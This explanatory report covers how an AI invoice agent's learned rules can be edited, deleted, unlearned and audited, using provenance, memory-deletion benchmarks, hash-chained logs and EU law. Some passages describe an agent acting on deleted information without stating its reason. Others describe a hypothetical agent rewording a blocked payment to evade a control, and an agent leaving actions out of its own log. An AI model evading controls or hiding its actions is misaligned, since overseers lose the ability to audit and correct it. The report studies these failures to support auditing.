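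| Preview | Change for the same patient | Change when applied across patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected performance only | +11.5% | +2.4% |
| Expected performance and map | +36.4% | −5.1% |

The map helped people make edits that fit an individual patient, but those edits did more harm when applied to everyone. So a company that lets staff correct rules case by case should limit each edit to the case it was made for until it has tested the edit on others.

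An overall score can hide harm to a small group. The pneumonia model that Wang and colleagues examined gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. A physician and other team members feared that the oldest patients might miss out on care, so they raised those patients' predicted risk. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. But the edit affected 28 patients in the sample, disproportionately women, and the model now misclassified two of them as high-risk. The team may have been right to accept those false alarms, but they could make that choice only because GAM Changer shows results for the affected patients separately.

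Version 2 of R17 needs the same treatment. Suppose very small domestic distributors are exempt from tax registration and so have no registration number. Version 2 could then reject any of their invoices for foreign goods, but a test on several hundred ordinary invoices might include none of these. The company should list the stored invoices whose outcome the edit changes and examine them by type of supplier.

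### Experts who disagree

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people might have little experience of borrowing, but they disagreed about what to do. Two raised the scores anyway, one because other inputs already covered borrowing experience and the other because a lender should not punish people for having no debt. A third left the pattern in place, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts before changing it.

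Someone who argues that a lender should not punish people for having no debt is objecting to the policy, so better repayment data would not resolve the objection. Edits to medical models can also depend on values. The physician who edited a model for sepsis in children preferred false alarms to missed cases, but Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening.

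They propose recording the reason for each edit, developing shared guidelines for editing, and studying the question further with experts and with the people whom edited models affect. The company could also keep the rejected argument in R17's record. If the clerk and a tax adviser disagree about whether a distributor must quote a number, they can look up the law. But if they agree on the law and disagree about whether to hold up a small firm's payment, the head of accounts has to choose, and a later reader should be able to see the alternative.

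The people affected by the decisions are largely missing from this research. Participants were mostly students, clinicians, data scientists and paid online workers, and no study tested whether a patient, loan applicant or supplier could use a rule's record to get a decision changed.

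## Deleting a rule and what was derived from it

Suppose a new law requires foreign suppliers to register for a domestic tax number from January 2027, so the head of accounts tells the operator to delete R17. That instruction could mean four things.

| Operation | What the operator does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the rule | Stops the agent from receiving or applying R17 | The text and everything derived from it |
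| Erase the text | Removes R17 from the rule store, logs and backups | Summaries and other rules that repeat it or rely on it |
| Retract what was derived | Withdraws or rebuilds every rule, summary and plan that relied on R17 | Influence that nobody recorded |
| Restore the earlier behaviour | Makes the agent act as if it had never had R17 | Payments the company has already made |

Disabling a rule, as Agent Gym does with its "enabled" flag, works well when the rule is merely outdated, like R17, because its text still explains the decisions made in 2026. Disabling is not enough if a rule's text contains somebody's bank details. Restoring the earlier behaviour matters most for a rule that should never have existed, such as one an attacker planted in a document the agent read, but changing the agent cannot reverse a payment it has already made.

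Besides deleting R17, the company needs to add a rule for the new law. An agent that learned about the foreign exemption in training would otherwise go on accepting these invoices.

### Which derived rules lose their support

By January, two other rules rely on R17:

- **R21** tells the agent to look a supplier up in the register before rejecting its invoice for a missing tax number. A language model wrote it after reading R17 and R12, an older rule that exempts private landlords. Either rule would have been reason enough for R21.
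- **R23** sends any invoice that R17 lets through to a clerk, who checks the total. The reasons for it are R17 and F4, a foreign invoice with a wrong total that the agent missed, and it needs both. (This is not the R23 from the ripple-down example.)

Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that tracks such support. The program stores each belief with one or more justifications, and each justification lists the other beliefs it depends on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. When R17 goes out, the program relabels everything that depends on it. R21 stays in because it has a second justification, R12. R23 goes out because its only justification requires both R17 and F4.

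A justification can also require that some other belief is out. The default "reject an invoice with no domestic tax number" might hold only while no exemption applies. When R17 goes out, the default returns for foreign suppliers without anybody adding it back. Doyle's program also rejects circular support. Without that check, if someone had edited R17's record to cite R21 as a reason, the two rules could keep each other in after their real grounds had gone. The program keeps beliefs that are out in case their support returns, so it retracts conclusions without erasing data.

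Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, in *Provenance Semirings* (2007), gave databases a way to write such support as algebra. Each stored item is a variable. A product means that a result needed all of its factors, and a sum means that any one of its terms would have been enough:

R21 = R17 + R12

R23 = R17 × F4

Deleting R17 means setting it to zero. R21 becomes 0 + R12 = R12, so it still has support. R23 becomes 0 × F4 = 0, so it loses its support. The same calculation works for longer chains. If a checklist needs both R21 and R12, its support is (R17 + R12) × R12 = R17 × R12 + R12². After the deletion, R12² remains, and the square means that the checklist relies on R12 twice.

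These expressions, called provenance polynomials, can also show how much evidence the company requires for a rule. If one failure is enough, R17 = F1 + F2 + F3. If the company requires two, R17 = F1 × F2 + F1 × F3 + F2 × F3. In the second case, if an auditor strikes out F2, F1 × F3 remains and still justifies the rule. If the auditor also strikes out F1, no pair remains to justify it.

A plain list of sources loses this information. R21's list would be "R17, R12" and R23's would be "R17, F4", which doesn't show that one rule survives and the other doesn't. A database can work out the difference from the query that combined the records. A language model that reads two rules and writes a third doesn't indicate whether the third needed both, so a person has to judge.

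R21 also needs new wording, because the model that wrote it had read both rules. It might have written "some suppliers, such as foreign firms and private landlords, have no tax number", and half of that example will be false in January. The polynomial shows only that R21 still has a basis, so the company should have it rewritten from R12 alone. An answer in a database wouldn't need rewriting when one of its two routes disappears, because either route produces the same answer.

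### Deleted information that agents still reveal

Many memory systems do not trace what was derived from a deleted item. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) demonstrates the consequences in three commercial assistants. ChatGPT used a fact again straight after a request to forget it. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but referred to it later, because it remained in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting individual prompts left replies from which a reader could infer what the prompts contained. These are single demonstrations, so they don't measure how often such failures occur.

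*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured such a rate using invented user profiles, each with a secret code. The researchers ran every profile twice. In one run, the agent's memory received a message containing the secret, and a program built a summary of the memory and then deleted the message. In the control run, a neutral message replaced the one containing the secret. The researchers then asked the agent for the secret in both runs. Because the runs otherwise followed the same steps, a higher success rate in the run with the secret must come from the deleted message and not from guessing.

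The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revealed 136 of 200 secrets (68%) in response to a single direct question, and 128 of 200 (64%) on a second set of profiles with unfamiliar wording. The controls revealed none in either set. The summaries were the original messages joined together, so they still contained the secret word for word. These rates therefore show how often the model reveals a secret when a copy survives, and do not predict the rate for systems that write shorter summaries.

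A second experiment removed the complete copy of each secret. Each secret consisted of a region, a word and a number, which the memory stored separately along with a public rule for combining them. Three language models reconstructed the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing too, the models never recovered a complete secret but still often revealed the region and the word.

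Saleh and colleagues then used provenance to extend the deletion, with a program that retired every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages. Observed recovery fell to zero in every setting they tested. But the program had a complete record of sources, and the researchers had not hidden the secret anywhere else. They describe the result as an upper bound on what provenance can achieve.

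Rebuilding can work less well when a language model writes the summaries. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), describes an audit that planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories. Deleting only the raw messages left a worst leakage score of 0.20 for one language model and 0.22 for another. Writing new summaries reduced these scores by only about half, to 0.11 and 0.10.

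A faulty test can also hide the leak. In one part of *AfterDeleteBench*, two models scored zero because the researchers had asked for the answer in one format while the scoring program checked for another. One model's replies contained the secret in 77 of 104 cases, and the other's in 78. A company that tests a deletion should read some of the replies instead of relying on the score.

### A session that is still running

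*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies deletion in the middle of a session, when the agent may already have put the item into its notes and plans. The agent also has a cache of intermediate calculations, which saves the model from processing earlier text again.

When only the stored memory record was deleted, agents in three sets of tasks still leaked the item in 86%, 100% and 97% of cases, exactly as often as with no deletion. This result applies to agents that continue the same session, because they have already read the record. A new session that starts with a clean store would not have this problem.

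Telling the agent to forget the item looked better on ordinary tasks. But when Yao and colleagues tried six questions, including one about what the agent had been told to forget, at least one question always brought the item back.

An agent can also act on deleted information without mentioning it. In another test, a user stated a preference that ruled out one of two similar providers, then later withdrew the preference. Agents that had never seen it chose the other provider 32% of the time. When the researchers deleted the original statement but kept the notes based on it, agents did so 80% of the time and never gave the preference as a reason. An invoice agent could likewise keep applying R17 after it was deleted, even if a search of the agent's replies for "foreign supplier" found nothing.

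Yao and colleagues therefore judge forgetting by comparing the agent with a twin that never received the item. Their method, selective replay, returns the session to the point just before the item entered, then repeats the later steps without it. If R17 entered at step τ of a session with T steps, the replay takes T − τ + 1 steps. An agent that first read R17 at invoice 31 of 40 would repeat ten steps. The first 30 can be kept because R17 could not have influenced them. Every later step is repeated because it started from a state that R17 might have affected, and nobody can prove that R17 had no effect.

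With selective replay, the agents leaked nothing in any test and matched agents that had restarted from scratch. They reprocessed an average of 133 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 1,235 for a full restart. Much of that saving came from ordinary caching, which alone reduced the restart to 202 tokens. The rest depended on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the deleted item, and the experimenters supplied that information.

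To guarantee an exact match, the model must also always give the same output for the same input, and the system must be able to reproduce the tools' results. An invoice agent could meet those conditions in a test environment. In real use, it may have sent a payment after reading R17, or a clerk may have answered a question the agent would not otherwise have asked. Replay cannot undo the payment or the clerk's reply.

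### When everything depends on R17

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, treats a reply as dependent on every message that was in the prompt when the model wrote it. Anything the model later writes with that reply in its prompt also counts as dependent on those messages. Deleting a message also deletes everything that depends on it.

Under this definition, if a company puts R17 in every prompt, everything the agent writes depends on R17, even its notes on domestic caterers. Deleting R17 would then delete all the agent's notes since March. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model only the five most relevant earlier messages. If the company left R17 out of prompts for domestic invoices, fewer notes would be deleted, and those prompts would be shorter.

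In a test with invented personal facts, DeLLM reduced correct answers about the deleted facts from 100% to 2.5%, and answers about the other facts stayed correct. An ordinary assistant with memory that was asked to forget the facts still answered at least 96% of the questions about them. On a different data set, one model answered more of these questions after the request (95%, up from 89%). Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the request repeated the fact and so moved it closer to the question.

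A company without provenance records could search its store for text that resembles R17 and delete the matches. Ohrimenko tried this on 20 of the invented people. A fairly broad search left 9% of the questions about deleted facts answerable, but reduced correct answers about other facts from 100% to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate required a search so broad that correct answers about other facts fell to 25.8%. DeLLM can also miss related text, because it tracks dependence only through the model's replies. If a user says "I live in Paris" and later "I run beside the Seine", deleting the first message leaves the second in place.

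### Two ways to repair the store

MemoRepair and Synchronized Backflow Unlearning both follow recorded links from a deleted item to whatever was derived from it, but they differ in what they do next.

MemoRepair, which Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe, would handle R17 like this:

1. Withdraw R17, R21, R23 and everything else derived from R17, so the agent cannot use any of it during the repair.
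2. Work out which items it can rebuild from what remains.
3. Choose the ones worth rebuilding.
4. Rebuild and test them.
5. Return the ones that pass, and keep the rest withdrawn.

In the third step, MemoRepair scores each item as its value minus λ times its cost, where λ is the weight on cost. It then rebuilds the combination of items with the highest total score, but it can rebuild an item only if it also rebuilds the items it depends on. Suppose λ is 0.3, as in the main experiments, and R21 has a value of 1 and a cost of 5. R21 then scores −0.5 and is not worth rebuilding alone. If a checklist that needs R21 has a value of 3 and a cost of 2, it scores 2.4 and the two together score 1.9, so MemoRepair rebuilds both.

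*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Synchronized Backflow Unlearning (SBU), which first adds the deleted item to a blocklist so that memory searches no longer return it. The paper then gives two incompatible accounts of how SBU handles items derived from the deleted one. The formula removes every item that can be traced to it, while the text describes reference counts, which keep an item if other memories still support it.

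| Method | R21 = R17 + R12 | R23 = R17 × F4 |
|---|---|---|
| MemoRepair | Withdraws it, rebuilds it from R12, tests it | Withdraws it, and rebuilds it only if F4 is enough |
| SBU, by the formula | Removes it | Removes it |
| SBU, by reference counts | Keeps it, with wording that came from R17 | Keeps it, although it needs R17 |

The formula loses R21 unnecessarily. A simple count wrongly keeps R23, because each rule starts with two sources and has one left, and the count doesn't show whether one is enough. MemoRepair's approach is safer when the record is only a list of sources, since neither rule returns without a test. That test has to be thorough. When Zhao and colleagues checked only the format of rebuilt items, the false-pass rate was 88.6%. Checking only performance on old tasks reduced it to 29.8%, and the full set of checks reduced it to zero.

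In MemoRepair's experiments, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available after a deletion, correction or change of tool. MemoRepair left none available, because it withdraws them all first. After a deletion, it restored only 22.4% of the items it considered repairing on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only 24.6% and 5.5%, so most of the loss came from the deletion itself, not from MemoRepair's choices about what to repair.

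These results assume that the system has recorded every link. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. Losing a few links can have such a large effect because each missing link hides everything further down the chain. If R21's record omitted R17, MemoRepair would miss R21, the checklist that uses it, and anything based on the checklist.

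### Rules trained into weights

A company may move a very common correction from its rule store into the model. Suppose it trains the agent on 10,000 past invoices, 200 of which apply R17. The agent now accepts foreign invoices even when R17 is not in its prompt, so erasing the rule's text no longer changes its decisions.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Unlearning is exact if its possible results have the same probability distribution as those of running the same training procedure from the beginning without the chosen data. Xu and colleagues point out that agreement on a list of test questions does not establish this. Approximate unlearning allows some difference between the distributions, sometimes with a proven limit on that difference but often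 with only tests to support it.

Retraining the whole model without the deleted data removes the data's influence exactly but takes a lot of computation. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues reduce this by dividing the data into shards and training a separate model on each. They combine the models' predictions, for instance by a vote. To delete an example, they retrain only the model whose shard contained it. They also add each shard's data to training in slices and save a copy of the model after each slice, so retraining can resume from the last copy saved before the deleted example was added.

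With ten equal shards, forgetting R17 would take about a tenth of the full training, but only if all 200 of its examples were in the same shard. If the company had spread them at random, every shard would almost certainly contain some of them, and the company would have to retrain everything. It therefore has to plan for R17's deletion before training. Each model also learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy, and few companies could train ten large language models instead of one.

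Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. SBU trains the model to answer normally on the data it should keep, and to resemble a randomly initialised model on the data it should forget. The quantity it minimises is

L = L_keep + λT² × KL(p ‖ p_random)

where L_keep is the ordinary training error on the retained data, p and p_random are the two models' probabilities for each possible output on the forgotten data, KL measures the difference between them, λ sets the weight of forgetting, and T is a setting that smooths the probabilities. SBU cleans the memory before it changes the weights. Otherwise, the model could retrieve the deleted fact during training and learn it again. The reverse can happen too, when a model regenerates a fact from its weights and writes it back into memory. Wang and colleagues call this backflow.

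In a test on medical exam questions, with 100 to forget, SBU lowered accuracy on those questions from 89.3% to 73.0%, while accuracy on other questions rose from 91.0% to 92.5%. Cleaning only the memory lowered accuracy on the questions to forget to 85.7%, and changing only the weights lowered it to 74.3%, so most of the fall came from the weights.

A score of 73% doesn't by itself show that SBU failed, because a medical model can answer many of these questions from general knowledge. On another set of questions, a system with its memory rebuilt from only the retained data scored 72.0%, close to SBU's 71.3%. The right target for R17 is therefore the number of foreign invoices an agent would accept if it had never trained on R17's 200 examples, rather than zero.

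Zhao and colleagues show why a promoted rule needs both kinds of repair. They tested a model that had learned tool skills in its weights and also had stored notes about those skills. "Suppression" in the table measures how much of the learned material the model no longer showed.

| Repair | Actions using outdated information | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Stored items only | 0% | 12.5% |
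| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

Full retraining without the deleted data raised suppression to 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computation as the approximate method. SBU's weight update, adapted for the same test, reached 86.9%.

Another method, ToolDelete, comes closer to unlearning a rule because it removes a model's ability to use particular tools. Xu and colleagues report that deleting 20% of the tools reduced performance on tasks that needed them from 75.7 to 28.7, so the model kept some ability to do those tasks. Performance with the remaining tools barely changed (73.1 before and 73.3 after).

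Material that seems to have been deleted can also return. Xu and colleagues describe recovery through hostile prompts, further training, repeated sampling of answers, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. A strong enough attack can make a model produce almost anything, so a test needs a comparison with strings the model never learned. The company should also repeat its tests after every update, because training the agent on next year's invoices could revive R17 if some of them date from before the new law.

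When R17 was stored as text, it was a single entry that a program could skip. Training on its 200 examples changed weights that the agent also uses for domestic invoices. Later training has changed many of those weights again, so there is no longer a single entry to delete. The company could keep a copy of the model from before the promotion, but restoring it would discard everything the agent has learned since.

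A better precaution is to train R17 into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the company can detach from the main model. The company can then withdraw R17 almost as it would delete a written rule, provided that it has not trained anything else on top of the adapter or used the agent's output to train other models. Xu and colleagues warn that a withdrawn adapter may still be recoverable, so detaching it is closer to disabling R17 than to erasing it.

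### Personal data in a cited failure

Sometimes the company wants to keep a rule but has to delete a case behind it. Suppose the Norwegian design studio is a one-person business run from home. The trace of F1 contains the owner's name, address and bank account, and she asks the company to erase them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as records a company must keep by law. That exception may cover the original invoice in the accounts but not a second copy in an agent's rule store.

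If the company erases F1, F2 and F3 still support R17, which is enough if a rule needs only one or two failures behind it. R17's wording can also stay, because it contains nothing about the owner. A rule that mentioned "the design studio in Bergen" would need rewording. But the company would lose a cornerstone case that it reruns after every edit, and later readers could no longer check what happened with F1. Three substitutes for F1 would each preserve part of its value.

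| What the company keeps | What a reader can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted trace | See the facts that mattered and rerun the case | The remaining details may identify the owner |
| A digest of the trace | Check whether a copy from elsewhere matches the original | Nobody can read or rerun it |
| A synthetic case | Rerun a similar invoice after each edit | It does not prove that F1 ever happened |

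Redaction works well for R17 because the rule's condition needs few facts. The company can keep "foreign address, no domestic branch, no domestic tax number, supplier named as seller", along with the agent's rejection and the clerk's correction. It can no longer test later edits that depend on facts it removed, such as the supplier's line of business. If it keeps too much, the combination of country, trade, date and amount may identify one person.

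The operator also has to redact every copy. In the audit that Xu and colleagues summarise, replacing the secrets with a marker throughout the memory reduced leakage to zero, but they were known strings that a program could find. In the test with the withdrawn preference, the agents had paraphrased the preference in their notes, and redacting known phrases did not stop them from acting on it. When Yao and colleagues added the excluded brand's name to the list of forbidden strings and redacted every note, the agents behaved almost as if they had never seen the preference.

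A digest is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the digest, and a long, varied file is impractical to reconstruct from its digest. If the owner later disputes the decision and produces her own copy of the trace, the company can check whether it matches the digest. But a digest of a short field is easy to reverse by guessing. A program that tries a million nine-digit tax numbers per second can test them all in 17 minutes.

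A keyed digest prevents this, because nobody can calculate it without a secret key. Saleh and colleagues used one to stop an agent from writing a deleted secret back into memory. It blocked exact copies, but it was not designed to recognise a paraphrase or the same secret with different capitalisation, and it did nothing about copies already in the memory. A digest may also still count as personal data while the company can link it to the owner, so keeping one may not satisfy her request.

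**A synthetic case** is an invented invoice with the features that matter to R17. To check that it can replace F1, the company should run the removal test on both invoices before erasing F1. If the agent without R17 rejects F1 but accepts the synthetic invoice, the synthetic invoice lacks something that contributed to the failure, perhaps the long register entry in which the agent overlooked the address. A language model that writes the substitute after reading F1 may copy personal details. Its output is also derived from F1 by DeLLM's definition, so it must be deleted too. A clerk would avoid both problems by writing the invoice from a list of the necessary features.

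For R17, the company could keep a synthetic invoice for testing and a short redacted account as evidence, with the clerk's confirmation that the account matches the original. The record should label the invoice as synthetic. Otherwise, an auditor who finds three cases under "Cited failures" will count three real mistakes, when the company can now fully document only two.

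## What an audit trail can establish about accountability

Suppose that, before narrowing R17, the company paid J1, the invoice that names a domestic distributor as the seller. A year later, the tax office refuses to refund the tax on that purchase because the invoice lacks the distributor's tax number. The company's auditor opens R17's record and finds the head of accounts listed as the approver. The auditor now knows whom to question first, but the record doesn't establish who is accountable for the loss.

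### Accountability, traceability and blame

One party is accountable to another when it has to explain and justify its conduct, and the other can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives similar conditions: identifiable actors, a way to question them and hold them responsible, possible consequences, and records that support all of this. The head of accounts is accountable to the finance director, who can ask why R17 went live and can withdraw the authority to approve rules. The company is accountable to the tax office.

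Traceability is the ability to reconstruct events from records, and it can exist without accountability. If nobody outside the accounts department may see R17's record, or if those who see it have no power to act, nobody has to answer for the rule, however good its record is.

Blame is a judgement that somebody did wrong. People can blame the head of accounts without asking for an explanation, and someone who explains fully may have done nothing wrong.

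*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability more narrowly, as the ability to determine whether an agent complied with a policy and who was responsible if it didn't. It uses "auditability" for the system property that makes this possible, and "auditing" for reconstructing and judging what happened. The definition omits consequences, so a company could meet it even if nobody there ever faced any.

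### What an auditor can ask about R17

| Question | Record that answers it | What stays unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed R17? | The author field, which names a language model and the clerk | Who chose the model and wrote its instructions |
| Who approved it? | An approval entry with the person's name and the exact version | Whether the approver understood the rule |
| On which cases? | The traces of F1, F2 and F3, with the clerk's corrections | Which other cases the clerk saw and left out |
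| When was it in force? | Dated entries for the start and end of each version | Whether every running copy of the agent had loaded that version |
| Which decisions did it touch? | The label "R17, version 1" in the traces | Whether the agent would have decided differently without R17 |
| Who knew of objections? | A log of objections, with recipients and times | Warnings that people gave in person, and whether recipients read the others |

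R17's ten original fields cover the people, cases and dates. The company has to add the records of affected decisions and objections.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a log that could hold most of these answers. It combines technical events, such as a new version going live, with three types of human decision. Approvals let something proceed, waivers allow exceptions to the usual controls for a limited time or purpose, and in attestations somebody vouches for a fact, such as that testing is complete. For each decision, the log records a named owner, a reason, a scope, any conditions, and links to the evidence.

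They built a small Python library to show that such a log is practical. Their two case studies, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing assistant, are invented, and they did not test whether auditors reach better conclusions with the log. They also caution that a log shows the order of events but does not establish that one caused another. If R17 went live at 11:45 and the agent accepted a foreign invoice at 11:50, the company still needs the removal test to find out whether R17 caused the acceptance.

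### A hash chain with three entries

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log. The usual safeguard is a hash chain, which uses digests to link each entry to the one before it. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, which Ojewale and colleagues use, produces 64-character digests.

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
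| 1 | 14 March, 10:05: the clerk submits R17, version 1 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 14 March, 11:30: the head of accounts approves R17, version 1 | a41c | 7f09 |
| 3 | 2 July, 15:20: the clerk warns the head of accounts about J1 | 7f09 | c2e5 |

The program builds the chain like this:

1. It joins entry 1 to a fixed starting value, 0000, and calculates the digest a41c.
2. It joins entry 2 to a41c and calculates 7f09, which therefore depends on both entries.
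3. It joins entry 3 to 7f09 and calculates c2e5, which depends on all three.

To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculations and compares the results with the stored digests.

If somebody changes entry 2 to say that the finance director approved R17, the auditor's calculation gives 19bb instead of 7f09. If the culprit also replaces the stored digest with 19bb, entry 3's digest no longer matches, because it was calculated using 7f09. To hide the change, the culprit has to recalculate every digest from entry 2 onwards.

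Anyone who controls the whole log can do that almost instantly, and the new chain will pass the check. The company can guard against this by sending the latest digest to somebody outside its control, such as its external auditor. If the auditor received c2e5 on 2 July, a rewritten chain would not match it. That copy protects only the first three entries.

Removing entries from the end is even easier. Without entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the evidence that the clerk warned the head of accounts is gone. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but this holds only if the auditor has an outside copy of the last digest. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that without such a copy, even a signed chain that passes every check could have been rewritten.

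A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was false when it was written, or that an event was never logged. If somebody else used the head of accounts' password on 14 March, the chain will preserve a false approval. Nor will the chain reveal a missing warning if the clerk gave it in the corridor and nobody recorded it. Yue Zhao and colleagues cite a preprint in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

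A more efficient data structure has the same weakness. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) arranges the digests in a tree, so an auditor can check that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000 without replaying the whole log. The proof takes 448 bytes, the size of 14 SHA-256 digests. The system stops agents from altering the log, but Zhang concedes that someone with full control of the computer could rebuild the tree. Preventing that would require special hardware and outside copies of the top digest, and the system doesn't have either yet.

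### What a usable record has to contain

Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor must be able to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

The events leading up to a payment are easy to overlook. Suppose the agent tries to pay J1, a control blocks the payment, the agent changes the description and tries again, and a clerk approves the second attempt. A log with only the successful payment would look normal. The auditor needs a record of the blocked attempt to ask whether the agent was evading the control.

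The paper rates a log's trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 3. Anyone can change a level 0 log without detection. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries; at level 2, a hash chain links them; and at level 3, digital signatures let outsiders check them. The scale measures only protection against changes, so a level 3 log can still omit a payment.

*Auditable Claims* (October 2026) extends the framework from single actions to general claims, such as "a person approves every payment to a foreign supplier". To make a claim checkable, the company has to specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

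- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The company could rewrite its claim about payments as "every payment the agent sent to a foreign supplier in June met version 1 of the payment policy". That policy requires a signed-in member of staff to approve the recipient's account and the amount before the agent pays. The agent and an approval server run by another team each keep a log, and the bank's statement provides a third record.

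Yue Zhao and colleagues work through a similar claim about emails. For the June payments, the evidence might look like this:

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show which payments took place |
| Payment 1: all three records show the same account and amount, and the approval came first | This payment complied |
| Payment 2: the agent logged a clerk's "OK" in its chat window, but the complete approval log has no matching approval | This payment broke the policy, so the claim is false |
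| Payment 3: the agent's log names no approval, and a server failure destroyed the approval log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Payment 4: the bank shows a payment that is missing from the agent's signed log, and staff share the agent's account | Undecidable, because a person may have sent it |

Payment 2 fails because an "OK" in a chat window doesn't show that an authorised person approved paying that amount to that account. A draft internet standard likewise says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". But the draft's minimum log includes the requested action without details such as its recipient, so it could show that someone approved "pay supplier" without showing which bank account the payment went to.

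An approval entry that reads only "head of accounts approved R17" does not show which wording of the rule the approver saw. If the entry also includes a digest of the rule's text, the auditor can check that digest against the version that went live.

### Why the agent's own log is not enough

Yue Zhao and colleagues prove that no sound method can confirm the claim about payments from the agent's log alone. In one possible June, the agent sends three payments, all with approval. In another, it also sends a fourth without approval and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so any method that reads only the log must return the same verdict. Since the claim is true in the first case and false in the second, a sound method can only return "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they cover only the entries the agent submits.

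The bank statement solves this problem if every payment has to go through that bank. The auditor can compare the statement with the agent's log, looking for payments that the agent didn't log and log entries that the bank has no record of.

Disproving a claim that every payment was approved takes much less evidence than confirming it. One payment without a logged approval is enough, provided the approval log is complete for the relevant period. To confirm the claim, the auditor has to establish that no payment is missing from the records and that every one was approved.

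Allowing "undecidable" as a verdict keeps missing evidence from counting as proof of compliance or guilt. Nian and colleagues show that a single missing field can make a policy undecidable. If approval entries lack timestamps, the auditor cannot tell whether approvals came before payments, however many other entries the log has.

A company might try to benefit from this by deliberately losing unfavorable logs. Yue Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting a lost log as a separate failure, along with the verdict and the record that would have settled the case. They leave open whether a missing record should ever count against the company responsible for keeping it.

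### What the two papers tested

*Auditable Agents* (April 2026) includes measurements of separate parts of an audit:

- A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Nian and colleagues argue that such projects are unlikely to keep trustworthy records, but they did not measure the records themselves.
- A program that checks each action before the agent takes it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It also wrote signed, hash-chained records. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions.
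- A method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text, without using logs, was right for 82% to 87% of the text in tests with four to six agents. It works by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's output, so somebody has to set it up in advance.

The measurements suggest that keeping detailed records need not slow an agent down much. But the program that wrote those records was more reliable at recording which component took each action than at recording the chain of people and agents behind it. Nian and colleagues built all three tools and acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete audit of a working system.

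*Auditable Claims* relies mainly on proofs and an invented example. Yue Zhao and colleagues did not test the method, but they describe a suitable experiment in which researchers would plant known violations, remove some of the records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

The proofs assume that the audited party may omit its own actions but never invents them, and that the other record keepers are accurate and outside its control. A bank meets the second assumption fairly well, but the company's approval server may not if the team that runs it reports to the same director as the accounts department. The argument about missing payments holds even if the audited party invents entries, because false entries only make the agent's log less reliable.

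### What EU law requires, and from when

Four provisions of European Union law are most relevant here, three in the AI Act and one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| Provision | Main requirement | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and intervene | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
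| AI Act, Article 86 | People can ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk classification it depends on starts later |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects | 25 May 2018 |

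The later AI Act dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. Older papers, including Zhang's, give 2 August 2026 for these duties, but the regulation postponed them.

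A high-risk system that is already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Whether adding learned rules counts as a significant design change would depend on the rules and the system.

Article 86 probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the article itself, but it covers only Annex III systems, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until then. Once those rules apply, the explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

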